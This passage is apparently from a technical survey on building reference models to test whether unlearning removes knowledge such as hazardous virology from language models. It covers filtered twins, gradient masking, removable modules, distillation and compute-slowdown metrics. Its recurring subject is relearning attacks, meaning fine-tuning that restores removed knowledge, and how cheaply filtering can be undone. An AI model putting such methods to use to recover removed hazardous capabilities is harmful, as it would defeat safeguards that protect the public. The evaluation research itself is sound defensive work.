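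None of these models can serve as the reference for a model from another family, even one of the same size. Take Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 27 times as many as the Deep Ignorance models. Suppose an unlearned version returns to its old level after training on 1 million tokens of virology, while the Deep Ignorance reference takes 100 million to reach the level of its unfiltered twin. Unlearning may have left virology knowledge in the Llama model, or the model may have learned more chemistry and cell biology in its original training, which would help it learn virology faster from the same papers. The two models also had different target levels, and they divide text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't comparable. Only a Llama model trained without virology could separate these explanations.

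The suite can still provide evidence about the *method*. If RMU leaves most of the knowledge in the Deep Ignorance twin, a developer who relies on RMU elsewhere would need to explain why it should work better there. A good result on the twin would be weaker evidence, because RMU might still fail on a model that knows the subject better.

### Other paired releases

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) added material instead of removing it. Its "standard" models trained on a normal English corpus, and its "perturbed" models trained on the same corpus with extra text inserted, including book passages, made-up biographies and exam questions. The standard model therefore serves as the reference and the perturbed model as the twin. The core release has eight models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and 100 billion or 500 billion training tokens. The weights, data, code and checkpoints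 are all public.

In some ways this is a cleaner experiment than Deep Ignorance. The inserted text makes up at most 0.08% of the corpus, so the two training runs are otherwise almost identical. Wei and colleagues also removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted text, so the standard model can learn very little of it by accident. They randomly chose how many times each text appeared (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), so researchers can test whether often-repeated facts are harder to unlearn.

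The drawback is that a made-up biography is an isolated set of facts. Virology overlaps with immunology and genetics, so a model can work out some of it from what it knows of those fields. Hubble therefore suits claims about removing private details or copyrighted passages, but it provides little evidence about removing a field of science.

Older unlearning benchmarks use a reference model that takes less compute to make because it requires no new pretraining. For TOFU (2024), researchers fine-tune an existing model on questions about invented authors, then try to make it forget some of them. They compare the result with a "retain-only" model, fine-tuned from the same starting point on only the remaining authors. MUSE (2024) does much the same with news articles and books. The reference is exact for invented facts, but the task is also easier, because the model learned these facts in a brief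 final stage and nothing else it learned depends on them. *DiscoGen* (2026), a generator of machine-learning research tasks, still includes both benchmarks among its unlearning datasets.

A retain-only model can be a misleading reference when the facts to be forgotten are real. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) uses one as the "gold standard" for making GPT-2 Large forget Harry Potter. GPT-2's pretraining data probably included a fair amount about Harry Potter, so a model that skips only the fine-tuning text still has some knowledge of the subject.

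Models filtered for toxic text also exist. O'Brien and colleagues tested a set from a 2025 project by Maini and colleagues and found that the filtered models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behavior than the unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Whether or not they are right, these models can't serve as a reference for missing knowledge.

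Some of the 2026 work provides less to download. Glarou and Jaggi link to their code but apparently not their models, so anyone who wants the models would have to train them. That matters little at 1 billion parameters, where a run costs about $240. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their protein models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code because they had shown how cheaply an attacker could undo the filtering. Their paper gives the settings, but a group that wants the models has to rebuild them.

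### Does a published reference fit the claim?

- Is the claim about a method or about a particular model? A published pair can test a method. It can test a particular model only if somebody made that model from the pair's own twin.
- Does the filter cover the subject of the claim? The Deep Ignorance filter targets the biology in WMDP-Bio, so the suite can't support a claim about chemical weapons or hacking.
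- Did the twin learn the subject? If its score is within a few points of the reference's, use loss or look for another pair.
- Did both models get the same number of tokens, the same final training stage and the same post-training? If the unlearned model is a chatbot, the reference needs chat training too.
- How much did the filter miss, and how much harmless text did it take out? Where the release has several filter strengths, repeat the comparison with at least two.
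- Is the difference big enough to survive the lack of repeat runs? A tenfold gap in relearning budgets probably is, and a gap of 20% isn't.
- Is there enough forget-domain text for fine-tuning, with some left over that neither the twin nor the unlearning method has seen?

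## Getting several references from one training run

The Deep Ignorance suite covers one subject, so a team that wants to test claims about virology, hacking and nuclear physics has to make most of its own references. Three references and a twin, each trained separately at the Deep Ignorance settings, would cost about $184,000 in compute. Several methods can produce more than one model from a single training run, but most of them don't produce a filtered reference model in the strict sense, because the weights have had some contact with the forget domain or with the outputs of a model trained on it.

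### Sharing the pretraining stage

O'Brien and colleagues released two models that differ only in the annealing filter. Once a base model has been pretrained on 500 billion tokens, each additional variant needs only 50 billion tokens of annealing, one eleventh of a full run. The annealing takes about 1,400 GPU-hours, or $4,200 at the November 2026 price. Training five variants from one base takes 750 billion tokens, compared with 2,750 billion for five separate runs.

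Filtering only the annealing data of an unfiltered base would give a reference for any subject for $4,200, but the model would already have been trained on the subject throughout pretraining. If the documents that the Deep Ignorance word list flags are about as long as the others, they hold 42 billion tokens in pretraining and fewer than 5 billion in annealing, so the filter would leave 90% of the flagged text in place. The model might do worse on an exam, because annealing data is rich in scientific papers and exam-style questions, but it would still have learned the subject. Earlier learning can speed up relearning even when the outputs no longer reveal it, as Lee and colleagues showed with a bilingual model trained to imitate an English-only one.

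The shared stage therefore has to exclude every subject that any of the references must lack. But a base without virology, hacking and nuclear physics is a poor reference for virology alone, because it differs from an ordinary twin in three subjects. A team can restore removed data in the final stage, but the model then trains on those subjects only late in the run. Sharing works best for comparing annealing filters on one subject, as in Deep Ignorance.

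### Deleting the weights that learned the subject

With gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model trains on the full corpus, but the training software controls which weights each text can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. It works like this:

1. Before training, the researchers set aside a small part of every layer for the forget domain. In their main experiment this was 1 of the 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that then process each token separately.
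2. On text with a forget-domain label, the whole model makes its predictions, and the backward pass calculates a gradient (the basis for an adjustment) for every weight. The software then sets the gradients outside the designated part to zero, so only the designated weights change.
3. On text that is confidently harmless, the software switches the designated weights off before the model predicts. The other weights learn to manage without them.
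4. Text without a confident label trains the whole model in the ordinary way.
5. After training, the researchers set the designated weights to zero.

They tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. Biology articles, as labeled by Wikipedia's own topic classifier, made up 3.7% of the tokens. For comparison, they trained models on data filtered in two ways. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

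The table shows the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. A negative number means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Test articles | Gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

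The loss in general knowledge is small, though Shilov and colleagues give it as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The filtered models beat the unfiltered one on general knowledge because they spent the same compute on a larger amount of general text. Anyone who uses the masked model in place of a weakly filtered one should therefore expect a larger gap, equivalent to about 14% of the compute.

The middle row matters more for a reference. A model trained without the biology articles lost 7% on related subjects, while the masked model lost 38%. Medical articles contain some biology, so a model trained with a perfect biology filter would also lose more than 7%, and these numbers don't show how much of the 38% is collateral damage. When fine-tuned on biology, the masked model returned to the unfiltered model's loss at about the same pace as the filtered ones.

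The method's main attraction is that it tolerates missed labels. Once labelled biology text has trained the designated weights, they respond most strongly to biology, so unlabelled biology text should mostly change them too. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption and tested it in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. With all masking switched off, Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the designated weights than English text did. In the remaining weights, the gradients differed only slightly between the languages, so gradient size explains only part of the effect.

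To measure how much still gets through, the team left some Spanish unlabelled, deleted the designated weights and measured the loss on Spanish. They compared this with the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. In one run, 144 million unlabelled tokens had the effect of 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

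Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. At the largest size, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. This is encouraging, but the trend covers only an eightfold range of very small models, and Spanish is far easier to tell from English than virology is from immunology. Leakage is also measured as a proportion, and larger models train on more text, so the total amount that leaks can grow even if the proportion falls.

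It would be useful if the model before deletion could also serve as the unfiltered twin, but with the default settings it can't. The Wikipedia model already had an 85% penalty on biology before deletion, because so few of its weights had been allowed to learn the subject. Looser settings, which let biology text change more of the shared weights, cut that to 30%. But they also made the reference worse, with a penalty after deletion of 88%, compared with 95% for a filter.

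### Removable modules for several subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module to each layer for every subject, instead of reserving part of each layer. The realistic experiments used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.

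On virology text, the shared weights and the virology module make predictions together. Training always updates the module but updates the shared weights only half the time. On ordinary text, training updates the shared weights as usual, and in a fifth of the batches it also switches on a random module so that the shared weights work both with and without one. After training, anyone running the model can switch each module on or off, so four modules give 2⁴ = 16 configurations from one run.

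The published comparisons cover six of the 16 configurations: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. The most obvious reference has only the virology module switched off, but that configuration is one of the ten without published results. A team can instead use the model with no modules as the reference and the model with only the virology module as the twin. These two differ only in virology, and Roland and colleagues compared both with separately trained filtered models.

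They report compute ratios, where a ratio of 0.8 means that an ordinary model trained on everything had reached the same loss after 80% of its training. Their fullest published numbers come from a 26-million-parameter model trained on synthetic children's stories, where the removable subjects were four story topics. MaxEnt, in the last column, is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to give every possible token equal probability when its input is text on the subject to be removed.

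| Test stories | GRAM | Filtered models | MaxEnt unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main topics | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Topics kept | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Topics removed | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

GRAM is within 0.02 of filtering in every row, and fine-tuning undid nearly all of the unlearning. But children's stories about different topics have a lot in common, so even the filtered models did fairly well on topics left out of their training data. That makes it easier for two methods to get similar results.

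The realistic test used 800-million-parameter models, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four subjects. Over five configurations with three seeds each, GRAM again came close to the filtered models on both the kept and the removed subjects, and it resisted fine-tuning much better than MaxEnt. The fine-tuning used a fixed sample of only about half a million tokens per subject, repeated up to 200 times. The test therefore shows how far each model recovered with that sample, but not how much data or training it would need to relearn a subject fully.

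The team then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens per parameter. To save compute, they compared GRAM at each size with only one kind of filtered model, whose training data kept virology but left out the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to the filtered model's at every size. Both fell further behind the unfiltered model on the removed subjects as size increased. The team used three seeds at each size up to 800 million parameters but only one at 2 billion and one at 5 billion, so chance could hide a modest difference at those two sizes.

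GRAM takes no more training compute than an ordinary model, because Roland and colleagues shortened the training slightly to offset the extra modules. Using the cost formula and speeds from Deep Ignorance, the 5-billion-parameter run would cost about $6,000 and five filtered models about $31,000. The fivefold saving they report assumes a team needs five configurations. A team that needs one reference and one twin saves at most half, and has to get a more complicated training system working first.

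GRAM also works when some labels are missing. In a 400-million-parameter test where half of the training text had no labels, GRAM lowered the compute ratio on the removed subjects to 0.60. Filtering lowered it only to 0.85, because unlabelled virology text stayed in the training data. When labels are poor, a GRAM model may therefore be closer than a filtered one to a model never trained on the removed subjects. However, this result required changing the size of the modules, so the standard settings may not do as well.

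### Training a copy to imitate an unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a trained model and then distilled it into a student with random starting weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that the unlearning had hidden but not removed should not transfer.

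This largely worked. The team used three unlearning methods to make a 100-million-parameter model forget Korean and a 300-million-parameter model forget multiplication and division. Even at the most effective of ten learning rates, the students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a filtered model. The quality of the teacher mattered, and in arithmetic the RMU teacher's student was easier to retrain than the MaxEnt teacher's. The RMU teacher itself still got 6.8% of the forget questions right and had dropped to 62% on addition and subtraction, while the MaxEnt teacher scored 1.3% and 80%.

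A fresh student trains for as many steps as a new model, so the saving is in labelling. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and a filter has to judge all of it. To save compute as well, the team tried resetting the model only partly:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The mixing coefficient α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. The damaged model then learns from the intact unlearned model until it regains 95% of that model's performance on the retain domain.

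Lee and colleagues measured robustness as the share of the gap closed between the unlearned model and the filtered model after a relearning attack. More damage made the model more robust, but repairing it took more training. Closing half the gap took around 30% of the filtered model's training steps, and matching the filtered model took 60% to 80%.

Those percentages probably understate how much compute the method needs. Every distillation step also needs a forward pass through the teacher, which by the usual count adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the 6 that training needs. If the teacher is as big as the student and the batches are the same size, 60% to 80% of the steps means 80% to 107% of the operations. At full robustness, a team that already has a good filter might as well train the filtered reference.

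The method also did less well on a model that the team hadn't trained itself. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, the team's budget limited distillation to 300 million tokens, 0.015% of what the model originally trained on. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 55% to 49% with α at 0.25, and to 25%, the level of chance, with α at 0.6. With α at 0.25, the usable setting, the model resisted relearning on WMDP better than with unlearning alone, but its overall trade-off was no better than that of other robust unlearning methods.

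One objection raised online is that the unlearning step may be unnecessary. If RMU disturbs a model's predictions only on text that looks like the forget domain, the unlearned teacher is acting as a classifier. One could instead train an ordinary classifier, remove the text it flags, and distil the original model on the rest, which might work just as well.

But a teacher that has learned the filtered subject can pass it on through harmless text. Suppose a sentence that passed the filter reads "The virus infects bats", and the teacher has learned that the virus also infects ferrets. It will give "ferrets" a high probability at that point, and the student will learn the connection even though no remaining document mentions it. In the team's preliminary tests, filtering followed by distillation worked with English and Korean. With children's stories, where the forget and retain text were much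 more alike, the student still did well on the material that the filter had removed. Virology and general biology seem closer to the second case. Anyone building a reference can avoid the issue by pretraining without a teacher on the filtered text, which gives a model that has learned only from that text.

### Checking a substitute against a filtered model

A GRAM model without its virology module and a student of an unlearned model are both products of removal methods. Anyone who uses either as a reference is assuming that the removal worked, which is the kind of claim a reference is supposed to test. As with a leaky filter, any virology left in the reference would make a poorly unlearned model look good by comparison.

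This worry is real for GRAM, because its shared weights train on the forget domain. In the 800-million-parameter runs, the software sampled virology text at about three times its share of the data, and half of those batches updated the shared weights. The shared weights therefore trained on about 60 million tokens of virology text, drawn from a dataset of only 40 million. The results suggest that the module absorbed most of what the model learned, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

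The degree of removal also depends on how often forget-domain text can change the shared weights. Roland and colleagues varied this setting in the children's stories. The compute ratio on removed topics after fine-tuning was 0.78 when the text could never change the shared weights and 0.97 when it always could. The filtered models scored 0.87, so some setting in between will reproduce them, but a team needs a filtered model to find out which.

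Something similar happened in the largest GRAM run, at 5 billion parameters. The team had oversampled the four subjects in the smaller runs, partly to make up for a flaw in how the software combined gradients. For the largest run they fixed the flaw but didn't reduce the oversampling, and the model was better at virology, the subject it was meant to keep, than the filtered model. They could see the deviation because they had a filtered model of the same size and a trend from smaller ones. The paper's graph marks their guess at the correct value with a dotted line.

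A check should therefore use the same corpus and labels for both models and include fine-tuning, because matching outputs are not enough. It should also cover the whole course of fine-tuning. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their masked model and a weakly filtered one of equal general ability, the masked model's loss on biology fell faster at first, and the two curves met only later. They took this as a sign that masking had removed some of the biology only superficially. Stopping the fine-tuning early would have made masking look worse than running it to the end.

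Distillation needs the same check in each new domain. In another experiment with children's stories, the team made a teacher model unlearn stories about trees and distilled it into a fresh student. That student was vulnerable to relearning, although the same procedure had worked for Korean. There is no filtered model to check against for Gemma-2-2B.

If the check goes well, it gives the team an error margin for somewhat larger models. Suppose that at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the substitute's relearning budget is always between 0.7 and 1.3 times that of a filtered model, with no drift as size increases. Training the two filtered models would together cost about $12,000 at 20 tokens per parameter. The team could reasonably use the substitute alone at 20 billion parameters, where a filtered reference costs about $98,000. If an unlearned model relearned ten times faster than the substitute,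 the team could trust the verdict, but a difference of 1.3 times could come from the substitute's error. If the substitute's budget had instead drifted from 1.2 times the filtered model's at the smaller size to 0.8 times at the larger, the team would have no good basis for using it at 20 billion.

An imperfect substitute can still show that unlearning failed. Any virology left in the substitute makes it relearn faster, so an unlearned model that relearns much faster than the substitute has almost certainly kept a good deal. The exception is a substitute made by a method that also makes the subject harder to learn, as DETER did with medicine. The substitute is less reliable for showing that unlearning worked, because an unlearned model that relearns at the same speed may have kept as much virology as the substitute did.

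None of these checks was run near frontier scale. GRAM's largest comparison with a filtered model used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and Grok 4 used more than 160,000 times as much. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether post-training would preserve the separation between modules. A developer could use GRAM in a frontier training run and get references for four subjects with little extra compute, but for now it would have to either assume the references are accurate or train at least one filtered model much closer in size to its frontier model to check them.

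## Choosing a subject and a measure that small models can register

Small references are cheap to train, but a small model may know so little that removing a subject from its training data makes no measurable difference. Suppose a team trains a 500-million-parameter twin on all the data and a reference on the same data without virology, and both score 25% on WMDP-Bio. The team can't tell from these scores whether the filter caught every virology document or none, because the twin never learned enough virology to raise its score.

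Rathi and Radford had this problem even with medicine, which is a much more common subject than hazardous virology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical exams, the unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters scored too low to show whether filtering had any effect. Even the 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly after training on FineWeb, an ordinary web corpus, so they switched to FineWeb-Edu, a selection of its more educational pages.

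Changing the corpus costs almost nothing, but it makes the training data less like a frontier developer's. A team can also choose an easier subject, use a more sensitive measure or train for longer.

### An easier subject

Researchers often remove a harmless subject, or stand-in domain, in place of the hazardous one. The table compares three stand-in domains with the subject that the Deep Ignorance filters target.

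| Subject removed | Share of the training text | Closest retained subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, in children's stories | about 60% of tokens | The same kind of stories in English |
| Medicine, in FineWeb-Edu | about 9% of tokens | Biology |
| Biology, in English Wikipedia | 3.7% of tokens | Medicine, chemistry, environmental science |
| Hazardous biology, in web text | 0.9% to 8.4% of documents, depending on the filter | Medicine, genetics, cell biology |

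The figure for medicine is an estimate. Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the token filtering on the same corpus. They hid 9.2% of tokens at the setting that best balanced misses against false alarms.

A subject's share of the training data determines how much the twin can learn about it. A compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens, of which about 1.8 billion are medical. A subject with a 1% share would supply only 200 million. Shilov and colleagues think a real hazardous subject would probably have a smaller share than even the 3.7% in their Wikipedia experiment.

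Medicine is also much broader than the material in WMDP-Bio. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine on the topics in medical exams. It covers diagnosis, drugs, surgery, physiology, neurology, immunology and virology, but leaves out public health, psychiatry and pregnancy. A model trained without any of this material will predict many words poorly on every page of a medical journal. Removing only the methods for modifying viruses leaves most of the vocabulary in the training data, so the loss on virology papers should change much less.

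The third difference is how much the subject overlaps with the rest of the training data. A model learns hardly any Spanish from English stories, so a language is unusually easy to remove cleanly. That makes it a good first test of whether a method works, and Shilov and colleagues could run it with 64 million parameters. But a method that works on a language may not work on other subjects. The distillation method that kept Korean out of a student model failed when the subject was stories about trees.

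Medicine is a harder test because biology overlaps with it. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered medicine out of a 1-billion-parameter model's training data, the loss on correct answers rose by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology questions and 0.03 for other subjects. Some of the damage to biology probably came from the filter's imprecision, since more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical. Still, medicine is a more useful stand-in than Spanish for measuring damage to related subjects, because filtering out Spanish causes little of it.

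For most purposes medicine seems the best of the three. It has several large public exams, a model with a few hundred million parameters can learn some of it, and nobody has to withhold the results. The drawback is that medicine is a broad, common subject, so extending the results to a narrow, rare one needs a separate argument.

### A measure that moves before accuracy does

A multiple-choice exam gives a model credit only when it ranks the correct answer above all the others, so a model can learn a good deal before its score changes. The table shows two models' losses on answers to four invented questions, averaged over the tokens in each answer. Each model chooses the answer with the lowest loss, and the "best wrong answer" is the wrong one with the lowest loss.

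| Question | Reference, correct answer | Reference, best wrong answer | Twin, correct answer | Twin, best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Average | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Both models get only the first question right, so both score 25%. But the twin's average loss on the correct answers is 1.1 lower, so it typically gives each correct token three times the probability (e^1.1 ≈ 3).

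Glarou and Jaggi call the average loss on correct answers "task loss". They gave their models each question without answer options. At 113 million parameters, far below the size at which Rathi and Radford began to find exam scores useful, filtering raised the task loss on medical questions by 1.39. To reduce noise, they took four checkpoints from the last tenth of training, subtracted the twin's task loss at the same step from each, and averaged the differences.

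Task loss can also fall because a model becomes more fluent in medical language, which makes the wrong answers more probable too. In the invented example, the loss on the best wrong answer falls by 0.35 on average, so 0.75 of the 1.1 drop in task loss is a gain for the correct answer over the best wrong one. Scoring a cloze exam already involves computing the losses on wrong answers, so a team may as well report them.

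Loss on held-out text can be measured without an exam. Rathi and Radford measured it on medical articles from PubMed, biology articles from bioRxiv, and a mix of other papers. They first used a language model to discard articles on the wrong subject, then dropped unrelated tokens from the rest. Dropping those tokens matters because much of a medical article consists of ordinary words, which a model can predict without knowing any medicine.

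But text loss depends on style as well as knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their filtered 521-million-parameter model on PubMed until its loss on other PubMed articles matched the twin's, which took only 0.12 million tokens. Meanwhile, its task loss on medical questions went from 1.37 above the twin's to 1.54 above. The same thing happened at 113 and 224 million parameters. The models had apparently learned to imitate journal articles without learning much medicine, although the change of style may have hidden a small gain on the exam questions.

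A relearning budget based on text loss can therefore run out long before the knowledge has returned. Such budgets are still useful for comparing models fine-tuned in the same way. But a team should also measure task loss when text loss reaches its target, and continue fine-tuning if task loss has not also recovered. Giving the twin a little of the same fine-tuning before setting the target would remove some of the effect of style.

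### Converting loss into compute

Differences in loss are hard to interpret because the same difference can represent very different amounts of learning. As Shilov and colleagues point out, getting from a loss of 10 to 9 takes much less data and compute than getting from 3 to 2. Compute slowdown avoids this problem:

compute slowdown = C(filtered) ÷ C(unfiltered)

C(filtered) is the compute that went into the filtered model. C(unfiltered) is the compute at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on the same text. (The appendix to Rathi and Radford's paper has the fraction upside down, but their headline figures follow this version.)

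To find C(unfiltered), researchers train unfiltered models at several sizes and plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes. The points usually fall close to a straight line. Shilov and colleagues used the four sizes in the table below, with 20 tokens per parameter. The losses are invented for illustration.

| Unfiltered model | Training FLOPs (k = 6) | Loss on biology |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million parameters | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.82 |
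| 64 million | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.54 |
| 125 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 3.27 |
| 254 million | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3.00 |

Suppose a filtered model with 254 million parameters has a loss of 3.59 on biology. This is between the losses of the two smallest unfiltered models, and the line for unfiltered models passes through 3.59 at about 3.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Training the filtered model took 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so the slowdown is about 20. The filtered model predicts biology as well as an unfiltered one with 57 million parameters.

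The example matches a result from Shilov and colleagues, who reported a 95% compute penalty for their weak filter. The slowdown is 1 ÷ (1 − penalty), so a 95% penalty is a 20-fold slowdown. Large slowdowns of very different sizes have similar penalties. The 96% penalty for their strict filter is a 25-fold slowdown, while the 99% penalty for gradient masking is a slowdown of about 100-fold.

The smallest unfiltered model limits how large a slowdown the curve can measure. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute rises with the square of the parameter count, so a slowdown of S in a model with N parameters corresponds to an unfiltered model with N ÷ √S parameters. For the gradient-masked model, that is about 25 million parameters, fewer than the smallest model in the table has, so the slowdown of 100 is extrapolated. Rathi and Radford's models span a factor of about 890 in compute.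 Their slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a model with 22 million parameters, below the 61 million of the smallest in their series.

Small errors in loss also become large errors in compute. On the invented curve, a 1% change in loss changes the slowdown by about 18%. So a difference between slowdowns of 20 and 23 could easily be noise, while a difference between 20 and 200 could not.

### More tokens per parameter

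The Deep Ignorance models were trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, four times the compute-optimal ratio. At 20 tokens per parameter, training the same models would have taken 137 billion tokens instead of 550 billion and cost about $11,500 instead of $46,000. The extra text gave the twin more chances to learn virology.

Results from other models suggest that longer training can make up for smaller size. O'Brien and colleagues found that Google's Gemma-3 4B scored 61% on WMDP-Bio, while their own unfiltered model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 53%. They attribute such differences to much more training data and better-tuned settings.

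With a fixed pretraining budget, though, a higher ratio means a smaller model, so raising the ratio helps mainly when something else, such as GPU memory or the cost of fine-tuning, limits the model's size. If the size stays the same, the cost of a 1-billion-parameter run rises from about $240 to $960. The cost of every unfiltered model on the slowdown curve also quadruples, because each needs the same ratio.

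A ratio of 80 tokens per parameter isn't unusual for large models either. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on nearly 40 tokens per parameter and the 8-billion-parameter version on almost 1,900. A small experiment at 20 tokens per parameter is cheap but doesn't closely resemble either model.

Adding relevant text to the final stage of training takes less compute than lengthening the whole run. O'Brien and colleagues designed their annealing mix partly to raise the twin's WMDP-Bio score. Academic papers make up 23% of the mix, and a collection of instructions and exam-style questions makes up another 17%. The twin learns more from this mix than it would from ordinary web text. That helps in testing a filter but makes the result less representative of a natural corpus.

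### Scores that mislead

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing virology by picking the longest answer or by guessing from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues gave three large language models the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the correct option for the same 405 questions, or 31.81% of the exam. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" version.

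The drawback of the robust version is that the two models differed more on the questions it removes. On those 405 questions, the unfiltered model scored 73% and the strongly filtered one 49%, a gap of 24 points, compared with only about 8 on the robust questions. Filtering out virology shouldn't affect a guess based on the length of an option, so the unfiltered model was probably using real knowledge on many of the removed questions. Someone who knows the subject can often spot the one true statement among four without seeing the question. The robust score is safer evidence that a model knows something, but the full exam may be better for distinguishing two models, so it makes sense to report both.

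The cloze version prevents a model from comparing the options, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense unless the options are shown, such as those with "all of the above". This version is much harder. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72% on the full exam but only 46% on the cloze version. A small model may score no better than chance, and then only its task loss is informative.

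A low score sometimes means only that the model can't handle the exam format. Rathi and Radford's largest models scored 23% on held-out multiple-choice questions before training on 122,000 similar ones, and 66% afterwards. A filter could therefore create a false difference by removing exam-style documents along with the subject. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by giving the twin and a filtered model extra practice on nearly 99,000 filtered exam documents. Both gained about 2 points on the robust questions, so lack of practice didn't explain the gap.

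Loss can also mislead, especially when token filtering uses loss masking. The model sees the flagged medical words as context but is not trained to predict them. Its loss on medical text will therefore almost inevitably be high, even if it has learned some medicine from that context. The other form of token filtering, removal, replaces the flagged words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

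Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice exams and free responses. After chat training, the models answered common health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers for relevance, coherence and correctness. One model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. As a control, the models also responded to general instructions, to show that they could still write sensible answers on other subjects. A model can't easily use exam tricks to produce good free responses, but testing them requires chat training, a reliable judge and a model large enough to write coherent paragraphs.

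A model can also reach a very high loss by giving certain words almost no probability, and this suppression is easy to reverse. Shilov and colleagues corrected for it before measuring loss. They trained one adjustment for each word in the vocabulary, which can make a suppressed word more likely everywhere but can't teach the model where the word belongs. They also examined the losses on individual tokens to check that a few extreme values weren't producing the average. Both checks take little enough compute to use with any removal method.

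### Minimum conditions for a small experiment

- The twin has learned the subject. Its loss on the subject should keep falling as the models get larger, and the gap between twin and reference should be several times the difference between two training seeds.
- The test set includes a close neighbour of the removed subject and something unrelated, so that general damage doesn't pass for ignorance.
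- At least one measure is something the filter doesn't act on directly. For loss masking, that means exam answers or free responses as well as text loss.
- Any exam has a version without the questions that models can answer from the options alone. If accuracy is near chance, the team reports task loss for correct and wrong answers.
- The unfiltered models use the same number of tokens per parameter as the filtered ones, and the smallest is small enough to measure the expected slowdown. For a slowdown of 100 at 1 billion parameters, it should have 100 million or fewer.

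None of this requires a large budget. Training five compute-optimal models from 61 million to 1 billion parameters, all the sizes in Rathi and Radford's series except the largest, would cost about $340 at the November 2026 price. Training all five with and without the subject, using three seeds for each version, would cost about $2,000.

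## What filtered models have shown at each size

In a single experiment, Rathi and Radford reported that filtering sets larger models back further on the removed subject, but that repeating a smaller share of their pretraining is enough to undo the filter. This makes it hard to say at first whether filtering gets stronger or weaker with size.

### The gap in knowledge grows

In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, document and token filtering had more effect as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, document filtering caused a roughly 30-fold compute slowdown, so the filtered model predicted medical articles about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. Token filtering, which removes individual medical words, caused an extrapolated slowdown of more than 7,000-fold.

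Mixed documents probably explain much of the difference between 30 and 7,000. The document classifier flagged 18% of the corpus, but in 37% of documents, more than a tenth of the words were medical. So at least 19% of documents contained that much medical text and stayed in the training data.

Exam scores hardly reflect this difference, because every filtered model scored close to chance on two of the medical exams. The difference is clearer in free responses. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained without the flagged documents produced an answer about food poisoning but gave *Salmonella* and *E. coli* as the cause. The model trained without medical words described botulism as the formation of a larger cell in the body.

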